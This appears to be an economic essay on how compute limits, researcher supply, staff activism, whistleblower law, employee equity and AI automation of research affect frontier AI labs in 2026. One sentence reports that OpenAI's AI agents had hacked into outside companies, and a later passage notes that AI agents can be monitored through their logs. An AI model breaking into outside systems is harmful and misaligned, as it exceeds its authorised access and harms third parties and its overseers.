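A large payroll keeps research beyond the reach of compute rules only while people do the research. When AI systems take over research tasks, a company pays for inference instead of salaries, and the work runs on chips that regulators can count and restrict. So far, companies have only partly made this change.

If AI systems did all of a company's research work at the same cost as the staff they replaced, losing half its chips would leave the company with half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. With constant returns, research output would fall to 50% of its previous level whatever the elasticity of substitution. With human staff and an elasticity of 1, the company would have kept 55% of its output at a labor share of 15% and 68% at a labor share of 45%. Automation therefore makes compute limits much more effective against a company that used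 to spend heavily on researchers, but changes little for one that already spent 85% of its research budget on compute.

Thresholds for single models would miss most of this labor, because the compute that AI researchers use counts toward a model's total only when it contributes to that model's training. California's law covers some of the risk in another way, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

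The main objection is that the same inference work keeps needing less compute. If Larkfield spent its $600 million research payroll on inference at $2 per chip-hour, it could run about 34,000 chips all year. If the same work later took a hundredth of the compute, about 340 chips would be enough, fewer than half of the 760 H100s that trigger the US rule on remote access. Regulators could easily overlook a cluster that small.

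But AI researchers still need chips for their experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running the researchers and running the experiments. The table shows how much more research the same chips would produce if inference became 100 times cheaper and the company divided them optimally. The labor share now means the share of the research budget spent on AI researchers before the price fell.

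| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share 15% | Labor share 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 7.9 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 46 times |

At an elasticity of 1 and a labor share of 15%, cheaper inference would exactly offset a rule that halved the company's chips. To keep research from speeding up, regulators would have to lower the limit again each time inference became cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, they could eventually stop, because every experiment would still need compute. Even free AI labor would multiply research per chip by at most 1.4 at a labor share of 15%, or 3.3 at 45%.

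## What can be achieved through the researchers themselves?

Drawing researchers away from frontier companies does little to slow AI development, because the companies raise pay and hire replacements. Researchers can achieve much more by acting together. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed the dismissal of their chief executive in five days. But their power didn't come from the size of the payroll, and staff have seldom used such power to make companies more cautious. The money employees have made from their shares may eventually matter more than either departures or collective action.

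### What happens when researchers leave

Scarce researchers can command very large offers. Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion with the best possible bonuses and stock performance, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Tulloch refused, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his exit until Meta launched its Muse assistant. Kabir mentions a Meta recruit with a package of more than $1 billion who left after a year. This is probably Tulloch, in which case the figure describes the offer he turned down.

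Most people who leave a frontier company keep doing the same kind of work, so their moves affect which company is ahead but take hardly anyone out of the field. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, left OpenAI in August 2026, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left that month with three senior colleagues to found an AI startup. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had a two-year retention rate of 80%, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way.

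Suppose ten companies like Larkfield employ 10,000 researchers at $600,000 each, and a foundation hires 100 of them to work outside the field. The companies now compete for fewer people, so pay rises. Higher pay attracts newcomers from universities and other industries, and it also leads the companies to employ slightly fewer researchers. The table uses a labor share of 17% and assumes that companies employ 1% fewer researchers when pay rises by 1%, which is what the Hicks–Marshall rule gives when both of its elasticities are 1.

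| Extra researchers that 1% more pay attracts | Rise in pay | Researchers the companies lose | Fall in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 100 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50 | 0.08% |
| 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.03% |

If no newcomers arrive, the companies' total payroll stays the same. The $60 million they used to pay the 100 who left goes to the 9,900 who stayed, about $6,000 each. If the companies are racing and their hiring responds only half as much to pay, pay rises 2%, and they spend about $60 million more on a smaller staff. In every case, therefore, pay rises by a larger percentage than research falls.

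The foundation has to pay its 100 recruits about $60 million a year, unless they accept less for work they believe in. In the table's last row, that comes to $3 million a year for each researcher the companies lose on net. Hiring researchers away is a poor way to slow AI development, but if the foundation wants safety research, it gets the work of all 100 people, however many newcomers replace them at the companies.

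These figures don't account for differences in researchers' ability. In the poll described earlier, former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind thought research would go about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best person. Losing a few of the best researchers could therefore hurt a company far more than the table implies, but they are also the hardest for a foundation to afford.

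### Policies that change the supply

Immigration rules can change the number of researchers in a country much more than any foundation can. If Larkfield lost a tenth of its researchers to visa restrictions, its output would fall by 1.7% at its labor share of 17%, or by 4.6% if that share were 45% (both at an elasticity of substitution of 1). Losing a tenth of its R&D compute would reduce output by 8.4% at the 17% share. So a government that wants to slow down a company with Larkfield's labor share would reduce its output about five times as much by restricting chips as by cutting staff by the same percentage.

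Visa restrictions also send some researchers to other countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If the US had turned them away, many would probably have done similar work in China, so the main effect might have been on which country leads.

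The form of a restriction also matters, because a flat fee does more to keep foreign researchers out of safety organizations than out of frontier companies. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee is less than Anthropic spends on its average employee in a month, but it is two-thirds of a year's salary at a nonprofit that pays $150,000.

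Training programs add safety researchers instead of taking people from companies. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months. It has offered each participant a stipend of about $15,000 and a compute budget of about $12,000. Together, these roughly equal what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a week, although housing, offices and mentors' time add to the program's cost. In an alumni survey MATS published in 2024, 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. People who had left the field may have been less likely to respond, and some participants would have gone into safety research anyway.

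Companies hire many of the people these programs train. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and has said that more than 40% of the first group joined the company full-time. This is a success if the fellows do safety work there. It also means outside organizations have to compete for the same graduates. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is less than Anthropic's average cost per employee over two months.

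Still, money for salaries probably has more effect in safety research than in frontier development. Anthropic's fellowship has offered about $3,850 a week in pay and about $15,000 a month in compute, so pay is slightly over half of the combined amount. If that is typical and these programs buy the cheapest mix of labor and compute, 10% more staff would produce about 5% more safety research, compared with less than 2% more research at Larkfield. One fellowship is weak evidence, though, and some safety work now needs large models and a lot of compute.

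Limits on non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival for some time after they leave, have opposing effects. California has long refused to enforce these clauses, which is one reason researchers there can change companies within days. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a court struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to clauses of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

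Such a non-compete has the effect the foundation in the example wanted, and the company pays for it. If a tenth of the frontier's active researchers changed employers each year and each sat out 12 months, the active workforce would be about 9% smaller and research about 1.6% slower. But non-competes make it harder for dissatisfied staff to start a company with different priorities, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. They matter less to someone moving to a regulator or a charity, because neither competes with the former employer.

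### What staff have asked for, and what changed

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a signed letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Microsoft had said it would hire all of them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

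The threat worked because almost everyone made it at once and had somewhere else to work. Microsoft could give them the same work and plenty of chips, while OpenAI could not have replaced so many people. Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have fallen through if the company collapsed.

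The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and did not present his dismissal as a safety decision. But its directors answered to a nonprofit mission instead of investors, and were supposed to be able to overrule the company's management. The staff's response, the most successful collective action by AI researchers so far, showed that the directors could not overrule management against the staff's wishes.

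In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast cited above, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized. OpenAI dropped the terms, told former staff that they could keep their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

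Other companies changed their contracts as well. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic put similar clauses into severance agreements and stopped only after OpenAI's became a scandal. An Anthropic cofounder called the agreements ambiguous, but the critic cites former employees who say the clauses were explicit. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to end such clauses, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and outside experts, and protect people who went public after other channels had failed.

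Staff have had less success when they object to a customer. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google did not renew it. The company also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them in 2026 to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so a refusal by one company's staff might only have moved the work to another company.

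In July 2026, employees of several companies turned to a government instead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on the 28th, asks the United States to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It argues that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. One version lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the day after publication, and Willison (2026) gave a figure of 1,324 a few days later.

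Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it was hardly a revolt against management. Nobody threatened to resign, and the letter did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories were also a much smaller share of the workforce than in 2023. There were 1,324 of them, from several companies, and even if all had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only a quarter of its present staff.

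The letter did produce public commitments in principle. OpenAI endorsed it as a company and said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had recently paused training of its own models, but Altman said this was because its AI agents had hacked into outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's listing documents as saying that most of the slowing down has to happen across the whole industry. The one exception he notes is that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company.

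Six weeks later a single resignation attracted even more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Losing one researcher in a thousand would reduce Larkfield's research by less than 0.02%, so any effect Coxon had came from people believing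 him as an insider.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

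An engineer who trains models but doesn't assess their risks falls outside this definition, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. Neither law fits Coxon's complaint well, because racing a competitor is legal and he took his warning to the public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was drafted to cover serious dangers even when a company has broken no law, but it too is meant for reports to authorities or within the company.

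Anthropic's stock-market listing gives its staff further protection, because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee in any job could rely on that law if they reported that their company had misdescribed its safety testing in a filing. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect contractors and former staff.

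### Does a large payroll give staff power?

A company depends more on its researchers when their pay is a larger share of its costs, in the sense that losing a few of them reduces its output more. If a tenth of Larkfield's researchers walked out, its output would fall by 1.7% with a labor share of 17%, and by 4.6% with a share of 45%. Neither loss would force a company to change its plans.

A larger walkout, by nine-tenths of the researchers, would cut Larkfield's research by 32% at an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in the earlier table. A complete walkout would stop the research whether the payroll was $600 million or $60 million, as long as nobody else could do the work. The researchers' power therefore depends mostly on how many of them act together and how quickly the company can replace them.

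Two companies with the same payroll can differ a great deal in how hard their researchers are to replace and how willing those researchers are to leave. Suppose one employs 1,000 researchers at $600,000 each and another employs 100 at $6 million each. The higher pay suggests that the second company's researchers are harder to replace, and 100 people can agree on a demand more easily than 1,000. But each of them would also give up ten times as much pay by walking out, which makes them more reluctant to leave.

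Some staff can't easily threaten to leave. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. American labor law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it protects protests about what the company builds much less. A walkout at one company may also help its rivals. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said in a comment on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Gao was describing companies and countries, but employees of AI companies face the same problem unless they act across the whole industry.

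### Shares as a restraint

Most of the pay that frontier researchers would lose by leaving is in shares they have not yet earned. The engineer described earlier, who joined with $400,000 of shares over four years and saw their price rise tenfold, would give up shares worth $3 million by leaving after one year. Rival companies often offer to replace such shares, but a charity or government institute usually can't. Unearned shares therefore discourage people from leaving the industry much more than from moving within it.

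Shares that staff already own create a different problem. If an employee holds $10 million of stock and a pause in development would lower the price by 20%, the pause would cost that employee $2 million. Staff may still support it, as several very wealthy signatories of the July letter did. But it will be easier to organize staff around a demand that would raise the share price, such as bringing back a popular chief executive, than around one that would lower it.

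Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many of Anthropic's newly rich employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anyone who wants to leave might wait until then, so a wave of departures in mid-2027 would not necessarily mean that staff had become more worried about safety.

### Shares as a resource

Once employees can sell their shares, they can afford to quit, work for a public salary or pay others to do safety research. Anthropic encourages them to give by matching the shares they donate. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part, and that the company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each one donated by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who gives up $1 million of stock can therefore send $4 million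 to charity.

Shareholders bear the cost of the matching. Rijo reports a $2.0 billion charge for the third quarter of 2026, which was more than Anthropic's entire payroll for that quarter. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at a share price of $95, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company would add roughly $53 billion. These figures imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock would come from people with the higher match.

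Pledges and matches would total $76 billion. Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety, has directed just over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to Pollard. If a tenth of the $76 billion went to safety research over ten years, it would fund about 1,270 researchers at $600,000 a year each, or about half as many if each needed the same amount again for compute. Those researchers would come from the same limited pool, so some of the money would go to raising pay.

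Much less than this may reach safety research. Employees are also interested in global health and animal welfare, and many will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. The total also moves with Anthropic's share price. TechCrunch's figure for all of the company's charitable commitments fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion within days of the listing. That figure includes a separate $74 billion fund that Anthropic controls, but not the founders' non-binding promise to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

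Money on this scale could also change who is willing to criticize the company. A safety organization that expects donations of Anthropic stock benefits when the price rises. Staff who give away their shares pass that financial interest on to whoever holds the stock next.

### How much can employees vote on?

Employees' shares give them very little formal control over Anthropic. When it listed, the company created a class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders. These shares carry no right to profits, and their holders can vote only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these matters "specified protections".

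The founders control the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes, and would keep that majority even if each founder gave away 98% of their other stock. Employees who own ordinary shares split the other 49.9% with the public. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes go the same way as those of ordinary shareholders, so employees could matter in a close vote.

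*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the founders need the employees' votes, so employees can protect the trust for as long as they want to keep it. But in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, they could also help remove that safeguard. Their votes don't extend to which models to train or when to stop.

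### What changes as AI does more of the work

Policies that act on the supply of researchers, such as restricting visas or hiring people away, achieve even less as AI takes over research tasks. If AI did half of the research labor at Larkfield for the same money, people would account for about 8% of research costs, and losing a tenth of the researchers would reduce output by 0.9% instead of 1.7%. Funders of safety research might benefit, though. The $60 million that paid for 100 researchers could instead rent about 3,400 chips for a year to run AI researchers, if companies sell access to models good enough for the work.

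The power to stop work may not decline as steadily. While some tasks still need people, a company can't do without the few who perform them, and a small group can organize more easily than a large one, so automation could strengthen the remaining staff for a time. Their power would end once AI could do the last of those tasks acceptably, since a walkout would then only slow the company down. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in its filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Staff who want binding commitments from their employers therefore have reason to seek them soon.

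Whistleblowing gets harder when fewer people see what a company is doing. If ten employees know about a dangerous test result instead of 200, the company can more easily guess who reported it, and it is less likely that anyone will report it at all. The laws described above protect people, so an AI system that notices the same problem has no protected way to report it unless its developer builds one. Regulators could make up for some of this by requiring companies to keep records of what AI systems do in their research and to let outside evaluators read them.

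Employees' wealth is the one source of influence that automation might increase. If automating research makes the companies more valuable, the shares staff already own will be worth more even as their work becomes less necessary. Mostly early employees will benefit, and later hires may have neither shares nor bargaining power.

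## Does expensive labor push companies to automate their own research?

High pay gives AI companies a reason to automate research, but getting ahead of rivals is a stronger one. Halving Anthropic's payroll would raise its profit about as much as a 10% increase in revenue, and a single successful model can increase revenue by more than that. The companies' behavior also suggests this, since Anthropic's payroll grew almost sixfold in a year when AI took over most of its coding.

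### Three theories of what businesses automate

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, businesses look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a business wants to lower its total costs and has no reason to prefer saving a dollar of wages to saving a dollar of anything else. Larkfield spends five times as much on R&D compute as on research staff. Reducing its need for compute by 10% would save $300 million a year, compared with $60 million for the same reduction in researchers, so Larkfield would start with compute if the two were equally difficult.

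Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes two opposing effects on what gets invented. The price effect favors inventions that help a scarce input, because what that input produces is expensive. The market-size effect favors inventions that help a plentiful input, because more of that input can use them. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is below 1, the price effect is stronger, and a shortage of researchers steers invention toward making each researcher more productive. If it is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger, and invention goes toward making better use of chips. The plausible range for AI research is roughly 0.5 to 1.5, so either effect could be stronger.

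Market size also matters in a simpler way, because AI companies sell the tools they use. A coding agent that helps Anthropic's engineers also helps its customers' engineers, so the company would have good reason to automate software engineering even if its own engineers worked for free. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. That is almost ten times its annual payroll.

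Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) treats production as a list of tasks. A business gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. For research, the condition is

cost of an AI hour × AI hours needed to replace one human hour < cost of a human hour

Higher pay makes more tasks worth automating. But people also take on new tasks that machines do badly, so a company can automate a lot of work without employing fewer people.

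### When is an AI researcher cheaper?

Anthropic's average compensation of $106,920 a month comes to about $640 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At $2 per chip-hour, $640 rents 320 chips for an hour. An AI system that works at a person's pace is cheaper than the average employee if it uses fewer than 320 chips. About two-thirds of the $640 is stock, so the limit falls to about 115 chips if only cash is counted.

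AI agents can cost far less than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

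The agents cost about $22 per agent-hour. If a researcher costs $640 an hour, an agent could take 28 hours to do what a person does in one and still break even. At that rate, the two researchers' week would have cost about $51,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of checking the agents' work. If a person spends one hour checking every ten agent-hours, an agent-hour costs about $86 instead of $22, and three-quarters of that is human pay. The agent then saves money only if it takes less than about seven hours to do what a person does in one. A company with expensive staff therefore has a motive to automate the checking as well as the research.

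METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has measured the break-even point more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* explains its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, AI is cheaper. METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models had up to $10,000 each, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, far below the estimated $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest.

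The result depends heavily on the assumed pay. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1.5%. People would have needed about 24 hours to do the same, which costs less than $4,000 at METR's rate but about $15,000 at Anthropic's average. So the same model can be worse value than a volunteer but much better value than an Anthropic employee, at least if the employee is no better at the task. METR tested only models working alone, and more capable ones have come out since.

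### What a smaller payroll saves, and what a lead is worth

Anthropic's third-quarter payroll was $1.7 billion, or 10% of its $17 billion revenue. Halving payroll across every department would save $850 million a quarter, or 5% of revenue, if the AI replacements cost nothing. If researchers receive half of all pay, halving the research payroll alone would save 2.5% of revenue.

The value of a better model is harder to measure. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in under two months, to more than $40 billion, and the newspaper report that Willison quotes links the jump to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The table shows what such a gain would be worth to Anthropic, assuming half of any extra revenue is left after serving customers and paying cloud providers.

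| Change at Anthropic | Extra profit in a quarter |
|---|---|
| Half the research payroll, replaced at no cost | $0.4 billion |
| Half the whole payroll, replaced at no cost | $0.85 billion |
| 10% more revenue | $0.85 billion |
| 35% more revenue | $3.0 billion |

A company that released such a model three months before its rivals would earn as much as it would save by halving its payroll for ten months, even if it then lost the whole advantage. If its research stays faster, it can repeat this with the next model.

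Falling behind competitors is expensive too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, which is 78% a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by only 45%. Mowshowitz blames this mainly on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors', though he also mentions problems with data retention and claims that summer is a slow season. At the usual growth rate, revenue would have been almost $4 billion higher. If half of that shortfall came from weaker models, and half of the revenue they lost would have been profit, they cost Anthropic slightly more than half its payroll for the quarter.

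Counting stock at its current value makes the motive to cut payroll look stronger, but the recorded value is probably closer to what automation could save in future, because a company can't recover shares its staff have already earned. If the shares recorded at $1.1 billion in the third quarter were worth four times as much, payroll would be 29% of revenue. Halving it would save 15% of revenue, as much as the company would gain from a 29% rise in revenue.

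The two motives are also linked. Companies pay researchers so much partly because a lead is valuable, so the race both raises pay and encourages automation. A correlation between researcher pay and automation across companies would therefore not show that high pay caused the automation.

### How much of the work has AI taken over?

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on the company's stock-market filing, gives a figure of over 90% for September. The May figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Company leaders had earlier cited 90% or more, but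 their figure included scripts and experimental code.

A company can have AI write nearly all of its code without becoming much more productive. According to a guess in a post that a reader quotes on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, engineers become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

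Anthropic's count of code per engineer has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that an eightfold gain in coding would multiply a researcher's total output by √8, or about 2.8. He used a Cobb–Douglas function and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else.

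This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers must have spent less time coding and still produced eight times the code, so AI must have sped up coding greatly. If it is a good substitute, they must have spent more time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the eightfold rise.

Infobae reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted code in the same way for both figures. Kwa's formula no longer gives a stable answer for so large an increase:

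| Elasticity between coding and other work | Researcher output with 8 times the code | Researcher output with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 12 times |

Both columns assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times. Kwa also suspects that researchers have AI write tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. He estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

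Surveys give a similar range. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Participants in a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. These self-reports may be unreliable, because developers in a METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

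The estimate that Claude "led" 26% of research and development work in August comes from ratings of individual tasks, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's six-level scale. At the level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the tasks but at least collaborated on more than 90% of them. In February it had led less than 1% of the work.

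So Claude was grading its own contribution. The share of tasks AI leads also doesn't measure its share of the value, since choosing which experiment to run may take an hour but determine how much a month's work is worth. Anthropic says people are still better at such choices. And AI's share of tasks rises if it creates and leads many small tasks that nobody did before, even though people do as much as ever.

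### Does the spending look like saving?

Anthropic's personnel expense in the first half of 2026 was 5.9 times that of a year earlier, even as Claude took over the coding. If the company were automating mainly to save on pay, that expense should have grown slowly. In the third quarter it was only about 8% above the average of the previous two quarters. This could mean that AI had begun to replace hiring, but stock charges are too irregular to draw that conclusion from one quarter.

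Some of Claude's work doesn't save Anthropic any pay. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. At $640 an hour, that would have cost about $5 million, but Anthropic would not have paid anyone to do it. People also moved to other tasks, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. So much code now needs checking that human review has become a bottleneck.

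Anthropic seems to spend heavily on both AI and human researchers. AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If R&D took 60% of the third quarter's compute bill, the share press reports suggested for 2025, then 12% of R&D compute would cost about $700 million. Researchers' pay would be about $850 million if they received half the payroll. The comparison is rough because one week may not be typical and the 12% may include experiments that agents ran as well as the cost of running the agents.

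In return, Anthropic has gained speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

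More hiring probably couldn't have achieved this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress would require making each researcher four to nine times as fast, and that ten people don't get through a series of dependent steps ten times as fast as one. When a company wants speed, the cost of another employee is a poor guide to what it will pay for AI.

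Faster researchers also need more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that AI assistance gives a company a strong reason to buy proportionally more R&D compute. He calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half when this added compute is counted. If so, automation has raised the company's research costs.

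The companies' statements about their plans support the competitive motive. "Closing the loop" is Anthropic's phrase for a future stage at which AI agents can build and train models themselves. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, reaching that stage is the core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. This is his summary, not the filing's wording, and companies tend to list every conceivable danger in such documents. Still, the warning he describes is about competitors, not staff costs.

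OpenAI's Sam Altman expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". When Altman announced OpenAI's goal in October 2025, he also set a goal of having a research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 chips cost $3.5 billion a year, enough to employ more than 5,800 people at Larkfield's research pay, so saving on salaries would not explain the plan.

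### Will safety research keep up?

Automation could help safety research more than capability research, because safety research depends more on labor. Pay made up slightly over half of the combined spending on pay and compute in Anthropic's safety fellowship, compared with 17% at Larkfield. If AI gave both kinds of research ten times as much labor with the same compute, safety output would rise 3.2-fold and capability output 1.5-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. Even if AI only doubled the labor in safety research, safety output would rise about 1.4-fold, close to the capability gain from ten times the labor.

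Chan and colleagues give other reasons for optimism. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. People who no longer write code could spend that time on oversight, and AI may produce better tools for oversight.

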